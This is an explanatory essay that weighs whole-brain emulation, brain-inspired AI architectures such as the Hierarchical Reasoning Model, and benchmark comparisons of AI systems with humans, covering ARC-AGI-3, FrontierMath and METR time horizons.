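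Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the fly's visual system, using about 45,000 neurons wired according to the connectome. They did not know the strengths of the synapses, so they trained the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained neurons developed many of the response properties that researchers had measured in real ones, such as responding to movement in one direction. When the researchers gave the model incorrect wiring, it matched the real neurons much less closely. The connectome therefore improved the match beyond what training alone achieved, but the model still needed a task to learn from.

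### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems then explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team, which included Shiu, had connected his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. The program repeats four steps:

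1. An event in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses.

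The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements, but Eon modelled none of them. The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It also connected Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model but described its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

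Independent critics thought these details ruled out calling the fly an upload. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, similarly argued that a body that can already walk can make even random signals look like fly behaviour. It said an emulation should be judged by whether its internal activity matches a living brain's. Andregg replied in The Verge that there are levels of uploading.

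The critics are right about the video's limits, and Shiu's earlier comparisons with living flies are much better evidence about the brain model. Eon Systems could have made the demonstration more informative by running the same body with a scrambled connectome. If the scrambled fly had behaved as well as the original, that would have shown that the wiring contributed nothing visible. Eon itself warned against treating the results as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had not released the code that links the brain to the body, the only new part of the system.

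Later work suggests that simulating only the brain leaves out important parts of the nervous system. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea that the brain controls everything.

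### A cubic millimetre of mouse

Mice have about 500 times as many neurons as flies, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses. The largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. It then imaged the same piece of brain with electron microscopes and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected the output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons.

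MICrONS is a valuable dataset because it links neural activity and wiring in the same animal, so researchers can test how well one predicts the other. It did not reproduce any behaviour.

Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. It predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films, and part of the network transferred well to other mice. The team did not give it the connectome, so it is a good example of a simulation that is not an emulation.

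The Allen Institute for Brain Science took a more biological approach. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex in detail, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and adjusted the connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates. In 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model still produced the wrong pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex. They had to change the connections again and add feedback from other areas to correct this. A model can evidently match one kind of measurement while getting the underlying mechanism wrong.

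### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build detailed simulations of rodent cortex. In 2009 he said that a simulated human brain could be possible within ten years. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes in 2013. The EU paid about €406 million of the project's total budget of about €607 million, and partner institutions and member states paid the rest. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. The project then changed its leadership and focused more on shared data and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

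Blue Brain produced very detailed models. Its 2024 release covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team had no connectome, so its software placed neurons according to measured densities, allowed connections wherever their branches came close together, and then removed enough connections to match known totals. The model reproduced some of the activity that researchers see when they move a rat's whiskers, although the team simulated the whisker input by injecting current directly into neurons. The model had no body and did not reproduce any behaviour.

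The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that wiring of this kind is realistic only in a statistical sense. Many different settings of a model can also produce similar overall activity, a problem neuroscientists call parameter degeneracy. Adding biological detail adds settings, so without more data it becomes harder to know whether the model is right. The main lesson of both projects is that a larger computer and a more detailed model could not make up for missing measurements.

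### Runs at the scale of a human brain

Several teams have shown that supercomputers can handle enormous networks of simulated neurons:

| Simulation | Size | Speed | What it reproduced | What the team assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion neurons, 5.4 trillion synapses | 578 times slower than life | An eye-movement reflex, in the firing rates of one type of cell | Connections drawn from statistical rules |
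| Whole human brain, 14,012 GPUs (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | 65 to 119 times slower than life | Patterns in brain scans, and to some extent a person's ratings of emotional images | Connections estimated from brain scans, in blocks 3 millimetres wide |

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team that included the Allen Institute reported a similar simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which was also mainly a demonstration of computing. The simulation had about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it ran on the supercomputer Fugaku about 30 times slower than real time.

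Lu and colleagues fitted their model to brain scans and reported a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But a block 3 millimetres wide contains many neurons, and the scans show only their combined effect on blood flow, so many different networks could produce the same scans. The model also has between a twentieth and a half of the brain's synapses. Neither of the human-scale runs could have copied a particular person's abilities or memories, because no one had the data needed to reproduce them.

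### What the missing data would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data now limits brain emulation more than a lack of computing power. They estimate that a model of a whole mouse brain made of simple neurons would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which four to seven of Nvidia's largest chips could hold. But no one knows what values to put in that memory.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to map and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, which would raise the price, but better software could lower it greatly. They expect a full mouse programme to cost anywhere from $100 million to billions of dollars.

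For a human brain, equipment is as much of an obstacle as money. Imaging one within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds, and the images would fill at least a zettabyte (a billion terabytes). Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Recording neural activity may be harder still, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can't see single cells much deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect any foreseeable method to record every neuron in a living mouse. Anyone who wants to emulate a mammal will therefore have to work out how its neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Researchers could learn the rules for this in small animals. One team has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and is mapping the same fish's wiring, which should provide a good test of this approach.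 If the rules don't carry over to mammals, even a perfect human connectome would leave most of a model's settings unknown.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who later founded the Allen Institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves predicted this kind of difficulty in 2011. In their *MIT Technology Review* article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that a singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding, because each discovery about the brain reveals further details that need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories.

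Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which describe the brain. One byte for every synapse would take at least 10¹⁴ bytes, four million times the brain's share of the compressed genome, so the genome can't specify each connection separately. Most of the wiring must come from repeated patterns, chance and learning, and a scientist who understood the patterns would not need to study each circuit on its own.

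The biologist PZ Myers had already answered an earlier version of this argument in 2010. He objected that the genome mostly specifies proteins and is not a program for building a brain. A brain develops as those proteins interact with one another, with growing cells and with the environment, so deriving it from the genome would require working out all of those interactions. Kurzweil responded that he was using the genome only to set an upper limit on the amount of information in the brain's design, not proposing to derive the brain from it.

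Kurzweil's limit is reasonable as a claim about inherited information, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes before compression, the same as his figure for the human brain. Scientists have had that genome since 1998 and the wiring diagram for longer, but they still cannot emulate the worm. The limit also excludes everything a person has learned. It therefore better supports the idea that engineers could find a compact design for a learning machine than the idea that they could soon copy an adult's brain.

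Research on small brains also gives Allen some support. Since the worm's first connectome, biologists have identified 461 pairings of neuropeptides and their receptors, any of which might matter to a complete model. But Shiu's fly model left out nearly all such details and still made good predictions. The strength of the brake depends on how much detail a model can safely omit, which only experiments can settle.

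### Could emulation come first?

Copying a brain may not require a full theory of how it works, but people would still need to understand enough to know which parts to copy and how to check the result, so emulation does not entirely avoid the complexity brake. In *Everything and More*, a 2022 article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum concluded that emulation is no more promising than other speculative routes to superintelligence. He thought it looked more feasible than it is because the mind is popularly viewed as a kind of computation and because connectome research has succeeded in attracting funding. He also favoured the view that consciousness depends on biology, but this objection, like Searle's, leaves open how well a copy could perform.

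The experiments mostly support Mandelbaum's doubts about feasibility. In March 2026, Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. Researchers have mapped about 0.2% of a mouse brain in detail, so Eon would need either far faster mapping or a model with mostly estimated wiring. Such a model would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

Emulation of a human brain is therefore very unlikely to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI unless progress in those stalls for decades. Conventional AI might also speed up emulation, since better neuron-tracing software has already removed much of the human labour from mapping. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that, long before anyone could copy a whole brain, researchers might learn enough about how its circuits work to build a brain-inspired AI, which would use those principles without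 reproducing any particular person's wiring.

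## Tests of whether brain-inspired design makes AI more capable

Brain-inspired AI needs much less data about the brain than emulation does. Its advocates mostly point to neuroscience's past contributions to AI. In a 2017 review in *Neuron*, Demis Hassabis and colleagues credited neuroscience with several of the main advances in AI and expected it to lead to more. Anthony Zador and many co-authors, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, made a similar case in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They thought current AI lacked physical skills that even simple animals have, and proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave as skilfully as a real one.

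A stronger claim is that AI has advanced by copying the brain, so copying more of it will make machines match and then surpass humans. The founders of the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence acted on a similar belief. According to Fortune (2025), they turned down an offer from Elon Musk's xAI, then built a "brain-inspired" system that they thought could outperform current AI models.

The forecast could be wrong even if the history is right, because AI may already use the brain's most helpful features. The best test is to build the same system with and without a brain-inspired feature, keeping size, training data and computing power equal.

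### What deep learning took from the brain

Networks of simple units with adjustable connections go back to simplified models of nerve cells from the 1940s and 1950s. Convolution also clearly has biological origins. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in one small patch of the visual field, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into an artificial network in 1980, and LeCun later trained similar networks with backpropagation. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across an image, so it does not have to learn to detect edges separately at every position.

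Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew partly out of psychologists' work on animal learning. It also influenced neuroscience. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine neurons closely resembles the error signal that reinforcement learning programs already used.

It is less clear whether neuroscience inspired replay, in which a program stores its past experiences and trains on them repeatedly. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described the technique by 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 used the technique, and its designers compared it to the way the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, reactivates recent experiences.

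Backpropagation and attention, two of the most important parts of current AI, owe much less to neuroscience. Backpropagation sends precise error signals backwards through the network, using the same weights that carried the signals forwards, and nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that does this. Attention shares its name with a human ability, but in a language model it means comparing each token with the preceding ones and combining information from the most relevant. Engineers developed it for machine translation, and it became dominant largely because it trains efficiently on GPUs. The brain has been a useful source of ideas, but this history gives little reason to expect that copying it more closely will work better.

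### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient's model provides the clearest recent test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from the observation that higher areas of the cortex work on slower timescales than sensory areas. Their model (HRM) has a slow module meant for planning and a fast one meant for detailed work. It solves a puzzle as follows:

1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
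2. The slow module updates its own state once, using the result.
3. The model repeats these two steps and then reads an answer from the slow module.
4. It keeps both states and starts again from the first step, up to 16 times in total.

The last step is called the outer loop. During training, the program corrects the model's answer after each pass through this loop. Both modules are four-layer transformers of the same design, so the "planner" differs from the "worker" only in its learned weights, its inputs and how often it runs.

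HRM has 27 million parameters, and the team trained a separate version for each kind of puzzle on about 1,000 examples, plus altered copies for some tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles where the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, it scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus, on which the language models scored zero. The "nearly perfect" Sudoku performance that Wang and colleagues advertised came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

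The main independent check of HRM is *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles. On hidden tasks, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first result impressive for such a small model, then ran ablations, which remove or change one component to measure its contribution.

When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary, untuned transformer of the same size, the score was within about five percentage points of HRM's. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. The outer loop mattered much more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. The loop helped mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

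Wang and colleagues had biological reasons for the outer loop too, including the brain's many feedback connections. A defender could therefore say that a brain-like feature produced most of the score. But the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, already had a similar loop, so AI researchers did not need a closer copy of the brain to get one.

### Dropping the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and removed the biological rationale altogether. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a current answer and a separate set of working notes, and uses one two-layer network to update both. It updates the notes several times, then uses them to improve the answer.

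| Test | Ordinary transformer, one pass (27M parameters) | HRM (27M) | TRM (5M to 7M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard (shortest path through a maze) | 0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | 0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |

The TRM column combines results from two versions. The version that did best on Sudoku replaces attention with a simpler layer and solved no mazes.

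HRM passes error signals back through only its last two updates, a shortcut that Wang and colleagues defended partly as biologically plausible, while TRM passes them back through a full cycle of seven. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations, using HRM's shortcut in TRM lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 56.5%, almost exactly HRM's level. Much of TRM's improvement over HRM therefore came from fuller use of backpropagation, one of the least brain-like parts of deep learning. Giving TRM two separate networks, as in HRM, lowered its score from 87.4% to 82.4%.

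### Two speeds, tested again

Several groups have since tested whether the hierarchy helps. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) compared HRM with other networks of about the same size on Sudoku. A transformer that makes a single pass solved at most 0.4% of the puzzles. One that repeatedly refines a single state peaked at 51.4%, slightly above HRM, but its score varied widely during training. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of parameters. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku but worse on mazes and ARC-AGI-1.

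However, a difference in speed may be useful even if separate modules are not. TRM's Sudoku score dropped to 71.9% when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged its answer and notes into one state. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) recovered the loss by giving a single state many channels, some that change quickly and others that average the network's output over many steps. The model reads its answer only from the slower half.

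With no averaging, this model solved 55.0% of the test Sudokus. It solved 81.9% when every channel averaged at the same rate and 91.2% with a range of rates. The version without averaging had solved almost every training puzzle, so the slow channels seem to help by discouraging memorisation. This is good evidence, at least on Sudoku, for one of the ideas Wang and colleagues took from the cortex. But the mechanism is a simple moving average, which machine learning researchers had used in other recurrent networks for years.

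Sapient's own best evidence comes from language. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a billion-parameter version of HRM on instructions paired with responses. They reported that it rivalled open models two to seven times its size while using 96 to 432 times less training computation. That comparison changes the training data, the method and the architecture all at once. A second experiment separates some of these factors, with equal training computation for each model:

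| Model with 1 billion parameters | MMLU (general knowledge) | DROP (reading) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard training | 40.6% | 38.2% | 48.4% |
| Transformer, revised training | 53.2% | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| HRM, revised training | 60.7% | 82.2% | 84.5% |

The revised training grades the model only on its responses and lets it read each instruction as a whole. Neither change comes from neuroscience, but together they raised scores on all three tests more than HRM's architecture did. The architecture still added a substantial seven to nine points. Some of that gain probably comes from repetition alone, since a model that reuses its layers without a hierarchy scored 79.9% on DROP. The figures are the company's own, so independent replication would be valuable.

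### Small models with narrow skills

None of the small puzzle models is close to general human ability. HRM and TRM learn from an ARC-AGI puzzle's worked examples during training and store what they learn under an identification number for that puzzle. When they attempt the puzzle, they do not see the examples that a person would use. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's score fell to zero when researchers replaced the number with a blank or random one. The stored entries also make the models much larger than advertised. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) counts about 449 million parameters in them, 16 times as many as in HRM's network.

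The skills also transfer poorly. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), an HRM that solved 63.5% of ordinary nine-by-nine Sudokus solved none of the much easier four-by-four ones. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained models to find the missing operators in sums. When the totals were larger than the range used in training, HRM's accuracy fell from 92% to 13.8% and TRM's from 98.8% to 36.2%. Large general-purpose models have moved far ahead of both on ARC-AGI.

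### Spiking language models

Pan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, applied brain-inspired ideas to much larger systems, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They converted existing language models rather than training new ones from scratch. They replaced some or all of the standard attention with variants that need less computation, and they encoded the activity of units as spikes. The fairest baseline for the smaller model is therefore Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, from which it was converted. The converted model scored somewhat lower on standard tests, so the case for it depends on efficiency.

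*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), a report on the successor, says that the earlier 7-billion-parameter model began answering over 100 times faster when given four million tokens. The speedup comes mainly from a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, and networks without spikes can use it too. The report also gives a theoretical energy saving of more than 40 times, but this is relative to 16-bit multiplication, not to the compressed networks that spiking networks have struggled to beat. SpikingBrain is good evidence that a large language model can still work after conversion to spikes, but not that spikes make it more intelligent.

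### Predicting brain recordings

Researchers can also test whether capable networks come to resemble the brain. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in their first HRM paper. They measured how many independent dimensions each module's activity spread across and found about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. The ratio of three is close to the 2.25 that neuroscientists had found between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex, and it appeared only after training. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was correlational. It does not show that the difference helps the model solve puzzles.

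Most research of this kind uses regression. Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal, and record the activity of both. They then look for weights w that predict the response y of each neuron, or each small region in a brain scan, from the activity x of the network's units:

predicted y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Researchers test the weights on new pictures or sentences, then divide the variance the weights explain by the most that any model could explain, given the noise in the recordings.

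In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects accounted for about half of the explainable variance in neural responses in a high-level visual area of macaques. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict these responses better. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models, and the best accounted for almost all of the explainable variance in one set of brain scans of people reading sentences.

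Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised the visual research in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023. They argued that a network can predict brain activity while relying on different features from those the brain uses, because features occur together in natural images. For example, a cat's shape and fur usually appear together, so units that respond to the fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond to the shape. In experiments that separated the two by showing a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, standard networks of the time usually answered "elephant", while people answered "cat". Supporters of the prediction scores replied that such experiments can be added to the benchmark. This would make the scores much more informative, but by proposing it the supporters concede that a high score on natural images is not enough.

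The language results had a more basic problem. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three of the datasets Schrimpf's team had used. The earlier analysis had divided sentences at random between fitting and testing, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage often appeared in both sets. Brain activity measured close together in time tends to be similar, whatever the person is reading. In the main set of scans, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. When each passage was kept entirely within one set, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what a trained model could predict. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

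A high score also does little to identify which design is brain-like. Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision models in 2024 and found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted the human visual cortex about equally well when other factors were similar.

Even perfectly predicting activity in the visual cortex would not show that a model has human-level ability. A chimpanzee's visual cortex probably resembles a person's more closely than any artificial network does, but chimpanzees can't do algebra. Machines can also outperform people at a task without resembling the brain, as chess programs have done for decades. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the most accurate image classifiers had become worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the macaque's visual cortex.

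A more useful test is to add a brain-like feature to a network and measure what changes. In 2020, Joel Dapello and colleagues put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, at the front of standard image networks. The altered networks were much harder to fool with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture, though slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs. Copying biology made these networks more reliable but did not extend what they could do.

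### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, offered a rival explanation of progress in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human insight. Chess programs designed around human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search. In speech recognition and computer vision, methods built on human knowledge similarly lost to statistical learning. Sutton mainly criticized building in human knowledge about particular tasks, but he also warned against building in simple theories of how minds work.

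Vision is a good test because convolution is the most successful structure that AI has taken from the brain. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer to recognise images with almost no built-in assumptions about them. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million photographs, but slightly better after training on 300 million. Convolution had compensated for a shortage of training data, so it gave no advantage once data was plentiful.

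HRM and its successors fit this pattern fairly well. Their advantages were largest with about 1,000 training puzzles, and HRM-Text also used unusually little data. It is unknown whether a two-speed design would still help at the scale of the leading language models.

Neuroscientists have replied that Sutton's general methods, including his own work on reinforcement learning, owe a lot to research on brains and animals. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador points out that many animals can walk or hunt soon after birth, long before they could have learned these skills from experience. He argues that evolution did most of the learning, and that the genome passes on the result as rules for wiring a brain. He expects that copying some of this structure would let machines learn from far fewer examples.

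This reply is strongest where data is hard to collect. Text is plentiful, but a robot has to gather much of its experience in the physical world or in incomplete simulators, which is why Zador and colleagues chose animal skills for their embodied Turing test. If engineers built a robot as agile and adaptable as a squirrel just by training a general network on more data, the case for copying the brain would lose its best remaining example.

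## AI systems measured against people

Conventional AI copies very little of the brain, but it provides the most direct evidence that machines can match or exceed human cognition, because researchers can give a machine and a person the same task. The result depends on which people they choose. "Human level" can mean the performance of the average volunteer, the best expert in a field, or a large group that gets credit for each question at least one member solves. A machine can therefore reach human level by one of these standards but not another on the same test.

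### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the first coloured-grid puzzles, came out in March 2025. ARC Prize tested it on about 400 people. Each puzzle was solved by at least two of them within two attempts, but the average participant got about 60% right. AI systems of the time scored in the low single digits. By February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 3 had reached 84.6% in ARC Prize's testing, well above the average participant.

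ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games before launch. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores well by completing levels in few actions compared with that baseline.

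ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but this figure describes the testers as a group. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48%. One reason for the gap is that the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps off the public site, using two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of the earlier record the model receives. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the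 record when it gets too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

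TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison was misleading, but the article's title overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3% with nearly the same settings as Astra, though on different games, so a large part of Astra's advantage must come from the model.

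The adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Even Astra's 62.7% is probably better than the average tester would do, since the 48% estimate is for the public games and Sol scored lower on the unpublished games than on the public ones. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because other harnesses can raise scores a great deal. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a vendor's result for its own product, so it needs independent checking.

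### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, designed them around a definition from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For systems that reach the same level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is:

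intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other 190, their totals of knowledge plus experience are 20 and 200, so the first is ten times as intelligent at that task.

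On this definition, a high score means little without knowing what it took to acquire the skill. ARC-AGI-3 measures part of this by counting actions. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, but it acknowledges that this no longer holds for frontier models.

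However, the count starts only when the game starts, so it leaves out Astra's training, which covered far more text and practice problems than any person could get through. Chollet's formula counts the relevant part of that training, either as prior knowledge or as experience. ARC Prize tries to keep that part small by building the games from basic ideas that everyone has, such as objects and simple geometry. Outsiders can't see Astra's training data, so they don't know how much it had practised on similar games.

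People were also much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay people for almost 1,500 attempts at ARC Prize's basic rate of about $12.78 per attempt.

### Mathematics with and without known answers

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. Nobody has given the whole tier to a group of people, so it has no proper human baseline. The closest comparison is a contest Epoch held in 2025, where teams of mathematicians and students had half a day to work on a sample of easier FrontierMath problems. The teams averaged about 19%.

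OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives 97.6%. Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026 and, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key penalises correct solutions, so scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable. But QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and the corrections can't explain a rise that large.

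If a model has seen a test's questions or close copies of them in training, a problem called contamination, its score partly measures memory. Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems private, but OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has access to many of them. Scores on the problems that Epoch withholds from OpenAI are more convincing.

If the result is sound, it supports a limited version of the claim that machines can exceed people. The problems come from many specialities, and probably no living mathematician could solve nearly all of them in a reasonable time. Each problem's author already knew the answer, though, so a perfect score would not show that a machine had gone beyond what mathematicians collectively know.

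Solving an open problem would show that an AI system can do something people have not yet done. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network that stays in one piece when any single link is cut, one can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including a proof that certain solutions of the equations for fluid flow break down in finite time under an outside force, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. They also mention "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. They report these claims but do not check them.

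Outsiders can check an AI system's proof without access to the model, which makes it better evidence than a laboratory's own benchmark score. Some of these proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. A list of successes shows that AI can solve some problems, but readers can't tell how often it succeeds without knowing how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

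### How long a task can AI complete?

The research organisation METR measures AI against people by the length of the tasks it can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. They proceed as follows:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
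2. The model attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks. It is not the time the model spends working, which may be much shorter.

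The formula also implies that the horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, fitted this closely, with horizons of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. At 99% the horizon would fall to h/99, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes, although the curve is not very trustworthy at such high success rates.

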